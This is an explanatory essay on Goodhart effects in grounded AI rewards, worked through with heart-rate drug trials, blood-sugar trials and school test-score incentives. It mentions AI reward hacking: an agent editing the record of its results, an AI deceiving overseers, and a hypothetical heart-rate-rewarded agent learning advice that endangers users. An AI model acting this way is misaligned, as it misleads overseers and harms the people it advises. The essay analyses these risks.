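# Goodhart effects on rewards measured in the world: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

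## Grounded rewards and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". A later and blunter version is better known, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems to increase a number that is rarely exactly what they want.

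Some vocabulary helps here. The goal is what the people who set the reward want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The metric, or proxy, is the measured quantity that a person or a system optimises in the goal's place. The proxy gap is the difference between what the metric rewards and what the goal requires. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes the gap as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

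where x is the situation, y is what the system does in it, r* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward the system receives in training. The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities sit on the same scale, and often they don't. So the survey also gives a condition on order alone: a reward counts as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give.

### Where the reward comes from

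Reinforcement learning, in the definition that Sutton and Barto give in the field's standard textbook, is learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take. It tries actions, receives numbers, and shifts towards whatever brought higher ones. Often the number arrives late, long after the action that earned it, so the agent needs some way to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter overview, gives the usual formula, in which the agent tries to maximise

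r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes 100 steps after the next one carries about 0.003% of the next one's weight; at γ = 0.999 it carries about 90%. The time over which the reward adds up is the agent's horizon, and γ is one way of setting it.

The designer has to convey everything they want to the agent through the reward, a single number. Not everyone accepts that this is always possible. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the field's implicit assumptions the idea that all goals are well described as reward maximisation.

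In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed changing where the reward comes from. Silver is known for AlphaGo and its successors, programs that learned board games by reinforcement learning, and Sutton co-wrote the textbook above. They argue that developers of language models typically rely on prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action the model proposes before anyone knows what it would lead to. The action might be a piece of health advice, a lesson plan or a suggested experiment.

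Their objection to this is an argument about ceilings. A rating given in advance reflects what the rater believes will happen. An agent trained on such ratings therefore learns to produce what raters believe to be good. Suppose it stumbles on a strategy that would work better than any rater expects. The strategy gets a low rating, and training steers the agent away from it. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. (The ceiling sits at what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they could come up with themselves. A mediocre chess player can often see that a move was brilliant once someone has played it. But it's a ceiling all the same.)

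The alternative is a grounded reward, which they define as a signal that arises from the environment itself. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A language tutor's might be the student's exam results. They suggest rewarding an agent meant to reduce global warming based on measured carbon dioxide levels, and one meant to find a stronger material based on tensile strength or Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) from a materials simulator. They also list more than twenty quantities that are abundant in the world, including profit, sales, likes, income, error rates and energy consumption.

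People's reports also count as grounded rewards. A user can say whether a cake was tasty, how tired she feels after exercise or how bad her headache is. These reports differ in timing from an expert's rating of a recipe, because the user is reporting a consequence after eating the cake, while the expert is predicting one.

The successes that Silver and Sutton cite as evidence for this approach come from domains where the metric and the goal nearly coincide. One is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others are games, from backgammon to StarCraft II. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and the goal in Go is to win. Silver and Sutton concede that the older game-playing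 systems did not make the jump to "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". Problems where the reward is heart rate or profit are of this open-ended kind.

They also sketch a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that changes with user feedback, so that the agent doesn't pursue one fixed signal forever. They want agents to learn in one continuous stream over months or years, accepting short-term losses for long-term gains.

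Both men have since started companies to pursue the proposal. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton also presented the proposal to a large public audience in 2025, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

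### Choosing by an imperfect metric

A grounded reward is a metric, so Goodhart's law applies to it. A metric can stop being a good measure in several ways, which call for different remedies. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and David Manheim then worked them out more formally.

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a regulator, meaning whoever is doing the optimising, and a set of possible states of the world. The regulator wants states with a high goal value G but cannot act on G directly, so it sets a threshold c on a metric M and admits only the states where M is at least c. This selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, even though the regulator has not changed anything in the world.

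The regressional effect needs nothing more than noise. Let the metric equal the goal plus a random error:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

An option with a very high score on the metric M probably has both a high value on the goal G and a lucky error. Selecting for M selects for both, so G comes out lower than we would expect from M.

Some numbers show how much this matters. Take 1,000 fitness plans whose true benefit G averages 0 with variance 1, and measure each with an independent error that also has mean 0 and variance 1. The metric then has variance 2, and so a standard deviation of about 1.41. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

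(0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this comes to 3.24, so the winning plan should score about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 on the metric. Goal and error contribute equally to the variance of M, so on average half of a high score is benefit and half is error, and the plan's true benefit is about 2.29. With perfect measurement, the regulator would have picked the plan with the highest G and gained a benefit of 3.24. Noise therefore reduced the benefit by 29%.

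When the search covers a million plans instead of 1,000, the expected maximum is 4.87 standard deviations, so the winner scores 6.88 on the metric and delivers 3.44. The chosen plan is better than the one before, although the gap between score and benefit has grown from 2.29 to 3.44. It still delivers 71% of what perfect measurement would have found, the same share as with 1,000 plans. A noisier metric lowers the share (to 45% if the error has four times the variance), but more search still improves the chosen plan. Noise of this kind wastes effort and makes the results look better than they are.

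Measuring the winner again, with independent error, gives an unbiased estimate of its benefit but doesn't recover the better plan that the regulator passed over. In a large pool, finding the single best option is very unlikely. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the chance that the top item on one variable is also the top item on an imperfectly correlated one falls towards 1 in n, where n is the size of the pool, an effect known as "the tails come apart". Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. How much harm it does depends on the distribution of the errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that errors with heavier tails than the goal can make further optimisation useless or even harmful.

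The extremal effect arises when optimisation pushes into a range where the observed link between metric and goal no longer holds. It comes in two forms. In model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that was accurate enough over the range already observed. Suppose the true benefit of x minutes of some exercise is x − 0.01x², and all the data come from people who did 5 minutes or less. Over that range the simple metric M = x is off by at most 5%, so few analysts would include the squared term. An optimiser that raises x to 50 gets a metric of 50 and a benefit of 25. At 100 minutes the metric is 100 but the benefit is zero, so, unlike in the noise example, further optimisation has undone the earlier gains.

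In the other form, change of regime, even a perfect model of the observed range would fail, because a different relationship takes over beyond some point. The simple model is G = M + x when M is at or below a boundary a, and G = M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so that storms at the top of the scale do more damage than one would expect from the readings. In another of their examples, which involves no faulty instrument, wind speed varies with height in one way below the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it. More careful work on the existing data can in principle fix model insufficiency, but it cannot reveal a boundary that no observation has crossed.

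### Changing the metric by intervention

Regulators usually intervene as well as choose among existing options, and so do AI agents. The causal effect arises when an intervention changes the metric through a path that does not affect the goal. Unlike the effects above, it disappears if the regulator only chooses among existing options by their metric values and stops trying to change those values.

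Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by which variable the intervention changes. Fever illustrates two of them. A doctor wants to rid the patient of an infection, which raises body temperature and therefore the thermometer reading. A drug that lowers the temperature without treating the infection is an intermediary intervention, because it acts on a link in the causal chain between goal and metric. Dipping the thermometer in cold water is metric manipulation, because it changes only the reading. In both cases the reading improves but no longer gives information about the infection.

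The remaining case, intervention on a shared cause, is less obvious. Scores on two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains that skill in everyone may well raise both scores. But the skill now varies less between pupils, so the correlation is likely to drop, and what remains of it comes from other factors. The pupils need not be worse off, but problems arise when someone keeps using one test to steer the other as though the old correlation still held.

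None of this requires a mistake about how the world works. A planner who understands wind perfectly may still find that building a great many windmills in one place has slowed the wind they were meant to catch. A mistake about causes also does not by itself produce a causal Goodhart effect. Suppose the regulator wrongly believes that the metric drives the goal, when something else drives both. If the regulator only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant count the resulting failure as regressional or extremal.

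### When another party responds

The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own objective. That party may respond to the metric, or act on the measurement or on the people who run it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator has offered the other party an incentive.

Without an incentive, the pattern is close to Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily people use a social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts what it was supposed to monitor. In a simple model, the regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, where X is an error. The other party sees this and selects beforehand on M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by the regulator's error. For example, a supplier who knows a buyer's scoring sheet could put the features that score well only on the products it most wants to be rid of. Over the full range of states, with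 X centred on zero, M_A is uncorrelated with the other party's goal. Among the states the regulator selects, the correlation is positive, so the regulator's selection advances the other party's goal.

Goodhart effects that arise from an incentive are called cobra effects. The name comes from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. In the model, the reward changes the other party's goal to its old goal plus the regulator's metric, M_R. In a normal cobra effect, the other party then changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed, such as the number of cobras in captivity. In a non-causal cobra effect, the other party merely selects. For example, a salesman paid per contract may seek out the customers who sign most readily, many of whom will soon cancel. This makes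 the contract count a worse guide to lasting business, even though he has changed nothing in the market.

### Pressure and leverage

All four effects grow with more optimisation, which can mean either more optimisation pressure or more leverage. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours options that score high on the metric. Picking the best of a million fitness plans instead of the best of 1,000 raises the pressure. Leverage is how many of the variables behind the metric an agent can change, and by how much. These variables include instruments, records and people.

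Pressure and leverage can vary independently. A program that searches a fixed database of ten million compounds for the highest recorded strength applies enormous pressure but has no leverage, because it cannot change the entries. Noise will affect its results, and odd regions of the data may too. A technician who tests one sample a week applies hardly any pressure, but if he can recalibrate the testing machine, he has a good deal of leverage and can produce a causal effect right away.

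Theorists don't always separate search pressure from what the agent is able to do. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) comes close to the usage here. It ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, so two systems with the same evaluator can differ in pressure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a single parameter, λ, for pressure and treats a lower λ as a tighter constraint on the agent. A single parameter is enough to prove that an imperfect reward can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It is too coarse for sorting real cases, because a company can hold an agent's search effort constant and still give it the password to the database where the results are stored.

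### Objections, and a rule for sorting cases

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect isn't what Goodhart's law is about. Choosing basketball players by height alone won't find the best player, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. But if average skill keeps rising with height, even among the tallest players, then height is as decent a measure after people select on it as it was before. The post would reserve the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond this irreducible error.

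On this view, the fitness-plan example contains no Goodhart effect. The arithmetic tends to support the objection, because the regulator gets 71% of the attainable benefit whether the pool holds a thousand plans or a million. The regressional label is still worth keeping as a baseline. Anyone claiming that something worse has happened to a metric should first work out how much of the shortfall noise alone would explain.

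Usage of "regressional" has drifted, which is also a practical reason to be strict about the word. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the labels to coding agents and calls an effect regressional when the correlation between proxy and objective degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is an agent that, pushed hard for speed, writes fast but unmaintainable code. Under the definitions above, that looks extremal, since the correlation held at normal effort and broke outside the familiar range.

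The forum post's other complaints concern the adversarial category. One is that this category is defined in terms of agents and their aims, while the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Another is that the category is too broad, since it covers both badly shaped incentives, such as a tax schedule that gives people near a threshold a reason to earn less, and corrupted information, such as executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae inflating the earnings that determined their bonuses. The author wonders whether an AI system that deceives its overseers about its results belongs in the same category as those executives.

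Manheim's reply under the post suggests a solution. He had come to think that every failure involving several agents is at root a failure that could occur with one, and that misaligned goals or poor coordination cause it. If so, "adversarial" can be used alongside the other three labels, because it describes who or what caused the failure.

Cases can therefore be classified in two steps. The first identifies the mechanism, which may be regressional, extremal, causal or a combination. The second adds "adversarial" if a second party responds to the metric, or if the act targets the measurement or the people who run it. The fever drug, given by a doctor who mistakes the temperature for the illness, is causal. A nurse who cools thermometers because the hospital pays her for normal readings is causal and adversarial, and so is the cobra breeder. The salesman's contracts are probably regressional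 or extremal, depending on how unusual his customers are, and adversarial as well.

The last clause of the rule is stricter than the original paper. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who changes pupils' grades, and note that this is a causal effect if the teacher is the regulator but a different case if someone else is regulating the teacher. With a human teacher, one can usually find out which is true. A trained AI agent fits both descriptions. It is the designer's tool for pushing up a chosen number, so when it edits a record, one can say that the designer's own optimisation did so. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* leans towards this view, treating reward hacking (high reward without the intended result) as a property of the evaluator and not of the agents. But the agent can equally well be seen as a second party that was offered a reward and found an easier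 way to collect it, much as the cobra breeders did. Which description is right may depend on whether the agent has aims of its own, and that is hard to establish from outside. Under the rule, an agent that alters the record gets the labels "causal" and "adversarial" on either view, because its act targets the measurement.

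## Resting heart rate and blood sugar as measures of health

Resting heart rate is the first signal that Silver and Sutton suggest for rewarding a health assistant. It is cheap to measure accurately, and people with higher resting heart rates tend to have more heart disease. To test whether slowing the heart would make people healthier, cardiologists enrolled more than 36,000 patients in randomised trials, gave about half of them a drug that lowers heart rate, and recorded who died or went to hospital.

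### Three trials of one drug

The drug, ivabradine, slows the heart by blocking an electrical current in its natural pacemaker, without changing blood pressure or the force of the heartbeat. Beta-blockers also slow the heart, but they have several other effects, so when patients on them improve it is hard to know why. Ivabradine changes the metric and little else, which is why the review *Resting Heart Rate and Outcomes in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* calls it "an intriguing agent to test the heart rate hypothesis".

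Each trial's primary endpoint was the bad outcome the investigators chose in advance to judge the drug by. They report the result as a hazard ratio, the rate of that outcome on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio of 0.80 means a 20% lower rate on the drug, and 1 means no difference.

*Ivabradine for patients with stable coronary artery disease and left-ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2008) describes the first trial, BEAUTIFUL. The trial enrolled 10,917 patients at 781 centres, all with narrowed coronary arteries and a weakened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, which pumped out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. Ivabradine lowered heart rate by about 6 beats per minute compared with placebo. Over a median of 19 months, 15.4% of the ivabradine group and 15.3% of the placebo group died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalised for a heart attack or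 heart failure. The hazard ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

The same trial also confirmed that heart rate predicts risk. MDedge's *Ivabradine cuts coronary events* reports that BEAUTIFUL was the first large prospective study to show this convincingly in such patients. Yet lowering heart rate in the same group made no difference to the main result.

The BEAUTIFUL paper reports one encouraging sign. Among patients whose heart rate started at 70 beats per minute or more, those on ivabradine had fewer hospital admissions for heart attack, with a hazard ratio of 0.64.

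*Ivabradine and outcomes in chronic heart failure (SHIFT)* (Swedberg, Komajda and colleagues, 2010) reports a later trial of the drug in patients with heart failure, who had an even weaker left ventricle (an ejection fraction of 35% or less) and a heart rate of at least 70 beats per minute. EBSCO's *Ivabradine reduces heart failure mortality*, a summary for clinicians, puts the fall in heart rate compared with placebo at 11 beats per minute after 28 days and 9 after a year. This time the patients benefited. BMJ's *Ivabradine* (2010) reports that, of 6,558 patients followed for a median of 22.9 months, 793 on ivabradine (24%) and 937 on placebo (29%) died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with worsening heart failure, a hazard ratio of 0.82.

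Most of that gain came from fewer hospital admissions. Death rates from all causes were 16% on the drug and 17% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Swedberg and colleagues report that 5% of patients on ivabradine had an abnormally slow heartbeat with symptoms, compared with 1% on placebo, and 3% saw flashes of light, compared with 1% on placebo. But serious adverse events overall were less frequent on the drug.

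SIGNIFY, the largest of the three trials, was meant to confirm the encouraging sign from BEAUTIFUL. Fox, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Ivabradine in Stable Coronary Artery Disease without Clinical Heart Failure*, enrolled 19,102 patients who had coronary disease, a heart rate of 70 or more and no heart failure. Doctors adjusted each patient's dose, aiming for 55 to 60 beats per minute. After three months the average heart rate was 60.7 on ivabradine and 70.6 on placebo. Over a median of 27.8 months, 6.8% of the ivabradine group and 6.4% of the placebo group had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 1.08 (0.96 to 1.20), so the trial did not show the hoped-for benefit.

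The side effects were worse than in SHIFT. An abnormally slow heartbeat occurred in 18.0% of patients on the drug and 2.3% of those on placebo. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, occurred in 5.3% and 3.8%, respectively.

About 12,000 of the patients had angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) bad enough to limit their activity. In this subgroup, ivabradine lowered heart rates, and 24.0% of those taking it had milder angina after three months, against 18.8% on placebo. But 7.6% of the ivabradine group went on to have a heart attack or a cardiovascular death, the outcome that mattered most, against 6.5% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.18 (1.03 to 1.35). Fox and colleagues advise caution because the overall result was not significant, and the harm may be a chance finding. Even if it is, anyone designing a health reward should note that symptom relief was not a sign that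 the drug was preventing heart attacks.

### Why slowing the heart helped only some patients

Fox and colleagues conclude that in stable coronary disease a raised heart rate is "only a marker of risk" and that lowering it does not improve outcomes. Poor physical condition may both raise heart rate and make heart attacks more likely. Heart rate would then predict heart attacks across patients, but slowing the heart with ivabradine would leave the poor condition unchanged.

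Heart failure seems to work differently. The body responds to a weak heart with a surge of hormones and nerve signals, which over time reshape the ventricle and weaken it further, provoking more of the same response. Fox and colleagues suggest that a fast heart rate has different origins in the two diseases. If the fast rate helps keep this cycle going in heart failure, slowing the heart should give it some relief. A sub-study of SHIFT fits this idea. *Clinical Implications of Ivabradine in the Contemporary Era* reports that the drug modestly changed the heart itself, making the ventricle somewhat smaller and improving the share of blood it pumped out by 2.7%.

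BEAUTIFUL fits this pattern less well, because its patients also had weak ventricles but gained nothing on the primary endpoint. Their starting heart rates were lower, averaging 71.6 beats per minute, and the drug reduced them by less. That may be why the drug didn't help, but the trial can't establish the reason.

The failure in SIGNIFY could instead be extremal. A heart rate of 60 may be too low for these patients, so that the benefit of slowing the heart runs out and then reverses. Fox and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Expert Consensus on Ivabradine-based Therapy for Heart Rate Management* notes that the doses in SIGNIFY were high. But Perna, Vagnarelli and colleagues (2016), reviewing the trial in *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure*, note that it did not demonstrate this pattern. BEAUTIFUL used lower doses and reduced heart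 rate less, but its main result was no better.

Genetic evidence matches the results of the drug trials. Some people carry a variant of the gene HCN4 that slows the heart through the same current that ivabradine blocks. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* used this variant as a natural experiment, in which nobody chose a dose. The variant had no effect on the combined risk of heart attack and cardiovascular death, but it lowered the risk of heart failure (hazard ratio 0.90, from 0.83 to 0.98).

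The main effect here is causal. Like the fever drug in the previous section, this drug acts on a link between the patient's health and the reading. Better instruments or stricter auditing would not have helped. The electrocardiograms were accurate, and the patients' hearts really had slowed. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug. Servier, the drug's manufacturer, paid for SIGNIFY, and the published result went against its product.

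### Blood sugar: the ACCORD trial

Doctors judge long-term control of diabetes by glycated haemoglobin, the share of a blood protein that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. A healthy person's level is below about 6%, and levels are higher in type 2 diabetes. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites studies in which each extra percentage point was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths, after adjustment for other risk factors.

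Their trial, ACCORD, tested whether lowering the level to normal would save lives. It enrolled 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, whose median level at the start was 8.1%. One group aimed for below 6.0% and the other for 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any combination of drugs they thought would get a patient to the target. After a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%, and they stayed at those levels.

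The investigators ended the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months ahead of schedule. By then 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46). That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years.

The groups differed by 1.1 percentage points. If each point caused 12 to 14% more deaths, as the correlation suggests, the intensive group should have had about 12 or 13% fewer deaths than the standard group, but it had 22% more. Some of that excess may be luck, because the confidence interval only just excludes 1, and trials stopped early because of a bad trend tend to exaggerate it. But even the bottom of the interval is well above the predicted ratio of about 0.87.

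Among the other outcomes, non-fatal heart attacks fell by about a quarter, while deaths from cardiovascular causes rose by about a third. A reward that counted only non-fatal heart attacks would have scored the intensive treatment as a success.

### Was the target too low, or was the treatment harmful?

The harm in ACCORD could be an extremal or a causal Goodhart effect. If it was extremal, very low blood sugar is itself dangerous for these patients, so the link between lower sugar and better health reverses somewhere below 7%. If it was causal, the level itself was safe and the methods used to reach it caused the harm. Gerstein and colleagues leave both explanations open.

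The best evidence against the extremal reading comes from ADVANCE, a trial of similar size that reported at the same time. The ADVANCE Collaborative Group (2008), in *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes*, assigned 11,140 patients to intensive or standard control for a median of five years. The intensive group reached an average of 6.5%, almost exactly where the ACCORD patients ended up, and there was no excess of deaths: 8.9% died in the intensive group and 9.6% in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06). If 6.4% were a deadly level in itself, some sign of it should have appeared here. (The correlation, applied to the smaller gap in blood sugar in ADVANCE, predicts about 7 or 8% fewer deaths. The trial recorded 7% fewer, but its interval is wide enough to include no effect at all.)

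The intensive groups in the two trials reached the same blood sugar level, but the ACCORD patients started higher and their level fell quickly, by about 1.4 points in four months. They gained an average of 3.5 kg over three years, against 0.4 kg with standard treatment. Each year 3.1% of them had an episode of low blood sugar serious enough to need medical help, against 1.0%. In ADVANCE, the intensive group weighed only 0.7 kg more than the standard group and had 0.7 severe episodes per 100 patients a year, against 0.4.

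Evidence from individual deaths gives only weak support to low blood sugar as the cause of the excess deaths in ACCORD, though *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a recent review, treats it as the likely cause. The doctors who reviewed the deaths judged that low blood sugar had probably played a part in one death in each group. NEJM Journal Watch also reports that it accounted for few deaths, and MDedge, in a later review of the trial, adds that no particular drug explained the excess. The first review notes that later analyses found that patients who started above 8.5% were more likely to die. This fits the extremal reading poorly, because these patients began furthest from the supposedly dangerous range. They also had the furthest to fall, so harsh or rapid treatment fits the finding rather better.

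Two other studies provide weaker evidence. The VADT trial compared intensive and standard treatment in 1,791 military veterans for a median of 5.6 years, and earlier follow-up found fewer major cardiovascular events with intensive treatment (Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues, 2019, *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*). The trial was too small to settle a question about deaths. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reanalyses ACCORD, adjusting for patients who switched treatment, and finds that intensive treatment reduced deaths, reversing the trial's original result. But patients and doctors have reasons for switching, and an analysis that has to model those reasons loses much of the protection against bias that randomisation gave.

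On balance the causal reading looks more likely, although no one has identified which part of the treatment was harmful. The low target probably still contributed indirectly, by leading doctors to use treatments they wouldn't have chosen for a milder target. The typical patient in the intensive group never got below 6.0%, so doctors always had a reason to do more. They changed the drugs or doses 4.4 times a year on average, against 2.0 in the standard group. Aiming below 6.0% may therefore be unsafe even if a level of 6.4% is safe.

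### How medicine validates a stand-in

A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as heart rate or glycated haemoglobin, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates save a lot of time, because blood sugar responds within months while deaths take years to accumulate, but it is hard to know when to trust them.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding test in 1989. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

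P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The test requires that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict how they will do any better. All of the treatment's effect has to pass through the surrogate. A drug that lowers blood sugar and separately strains the heart fails the test, however well blood sugar predicts death among untreated people.

Since a single trial can rarely establish this, statisticians also look across trials. They plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome to see whether one predicts the other. Five trials are too few for a proper analysis, and their outcomes differ, but they are enough to show the problem.

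| Trial | Metric, treated against control | Outcome counted | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAUTIFUL | 6 beats per minute lower | Cardiovascular death, or admission for heart attack or heart failure | 1.00 |
| SHIFT | 9 beats lower at one year | Cardiovascular death, or admission for heart failure | 0.82 |
| SIGNIFY | 10 beats lower | Cardiovascular death or non-fatal heart attack | 1.08 |
| ACCORD | 1.1 points lower | Death from any cause | 1.22 |
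| ADVANCE | 0.67 points lower | Death from any cause | 0.93 |

SHIFT and SIGNIFY lowered heart rate by nearly the same amount but had different health outcomes. ACCORD lowered blood sugar more than ADVANCE did, yet its outcomes were worse. The change in heart rate or blood sugar alone was not enough to predict the change in health.

A doctor therefore can't rely on a correlation across patients, even a strong one from a very large study, to predict what will happen to one person whose heart rate changes for a particular reason, because people with different heart rates also differ in many other ways. The effect can depend on the patient, as SHIFT and SIGNIFY suggest, on the treatment, as ACCORD and ADVANCE suggest, and on which part of health is measured. In ADVANCE, intensive blood sugar control cut new or worsening kidney disease by 21%, so glycated haemoglobin was quite a good guide to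 kidney disease but a poor one to heart attacks and strokes.

Even a successful validation is narrow. It covers the kinds of treatment that the trials tested, in the kinds of patient they enrolled.

### What a heart-rate reward could teach an agent

No learning agent took part in these trials, so we can only infer how one would behave under such a reward. Suppose the agent advises people through a phone, and its reward is the fall in resting heart rate that a wearable records over the following months.

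Some of the advice it learned to give would be good, such as encouraging regular exercise, which slows the resting heart and improves health in many other ways. But exercise takes weeks to show up in the reading, and many users give up. A drug works faster and needs less willpower. In SHIFT, ivabradine had lowered heart rate by 11 beats per minute within a month. Without any information about the pacemaker current, an agent that tried both kinds of advice could find that encouraging users to ask their doctor for a heart-slowing drug earned more reward per user than encouraging them to run.

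It could also learn to discourage treatments that speed the heart up, such as reliever inhalers for asthma, some medicines for attention disorders, and thyroid hormone at too high a dose. Advice to use the inhaler less might lower the reading a little and put the user in danger. Trials of ivabradine provide no evidence about the safety of that advice. Letting an agent search freely over interventions is risky because validation covers only a few of them.

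Adding the other signals that Silver and Sutton propose should help, since a drug does not raise the activity score and a breathless user will complain. These signals help less when the drug improves them too. The angina patients in SIGNIFY had slower hearts and milder symptoms, and the agent would have been rewarded for both.

The missing signal is heart attacks, and a change in their rate is very hard to detect over a few months. In SIGNIFY, about 2.8% of patients a year had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. Among 1,000 similar users, that is about 14 events in six months. If the agent's advice raised the risk by 18%, as ivabradine may have done in the angina group, there would be 16 or 17, but chance alone moves the count by about 4 in either direction. A company with a million such users could detect the difference if it recorded the events and gave the advice to a random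 half of the users, which would amount to running a clinical trial.

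## Exam results as a measure of learning

Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an AI language tutor. American states have already rewarded and punished human teachers by exam results. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, report that by the spring of 2002 nearly every state held public schools accountable in some way for their test scores. California's incentive payments alone came to almost $700 million in 2001, and a teacher at one of the most improved schools could receive up to $25,000.

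These schemes are meant to ensure that pupils know the subject, but a test can include only a few dozen questions about it. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) lists the unintended results of such policies, including inflated scores, a narrowed curriculum, cheating, and triage (concentrating on the pupils whose scores matter most to the school's rating). Scores also contain measurement error, even when none of these problems occur.

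### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

The median American elementary school had 69 pupils in each grade, so a few unusually able or disruptive children could shift the school's average score. If pupils' test scores within a school have variance σ², the average of n pupils has a sampling variance of σ²/n. A school with a quarter as many pupils therefore has four times the sampling variance.

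Schools also differ less than people tend to assume. Only 10 to 15% of the variation in pupils' scores lies between schools, and the rest is between pupils in the same school. If the share is 12% and the total variance is 1, the sampling error for 69 pupils has a standard deviation of √(0.88/69), or about 0.11, while school averages have a standard deviation of √0.12, or about 0.35. A 95% confidence interval for a truly average school then runs from roughly the 26th to the 74th percentile of schools. Kane and Staiger's estimate is almost the same, from the 25th to the 75th.

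The correlation between a school's score changes in consecutive years shows how much of the change is temporary. If scores were pure noise, with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ in three successive years, the first change would be e₂ − e₁ and the second would be e₃ − e₂. The error e₂ appears in both with opposite signs, so the correlation would be −0.5. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, so about 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary.

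Kane and Staiger also used a related method to estimate how much of the variance between schools came from sampling error and one-off shocks, such as a dog barking outside on the day of the test.

| Measure of a school | Temporary share, smallest fifth of schools | Temporary share, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain of the same pupils over a year | 56% | 34% |
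| Change in average score since last year | over 80% | over 60% |

Average scores are the most stable of the three measures, but much of that stability may come from the families a school serves. Score gains are a fairer measure of teaching, but they are noisier.

North Carolina gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools with the largest gains. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools were recognized at least once, 23 times the rate among the largest tenth. The small schools were no better on average, but their gains had over four times the variance, which put them at the bottom as well. All but one of the elementary schools that received a state assistance team for poor results were among the smallest 40%.

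This is the regressional effect, and as in the fitness-plan example, selecting on a noisy score still finds better schools than picking at random. But the noise also distorted the incentives. A large school had almost no chance of a top-25 award however hard its teachers worked, and could have improved its chances by splitting into smaller units. In California, a school won an award only if each of its larger ethnic groups also improved, which Kane and Staiger compare to flipping a coin for each group and needing heads every time. Among small schools, diverse ones had slightly larger score gains than homogeneous ones but were only slightly more than half as likely to win, so a district could have nearly doubled its schools' chances by segregating its students.

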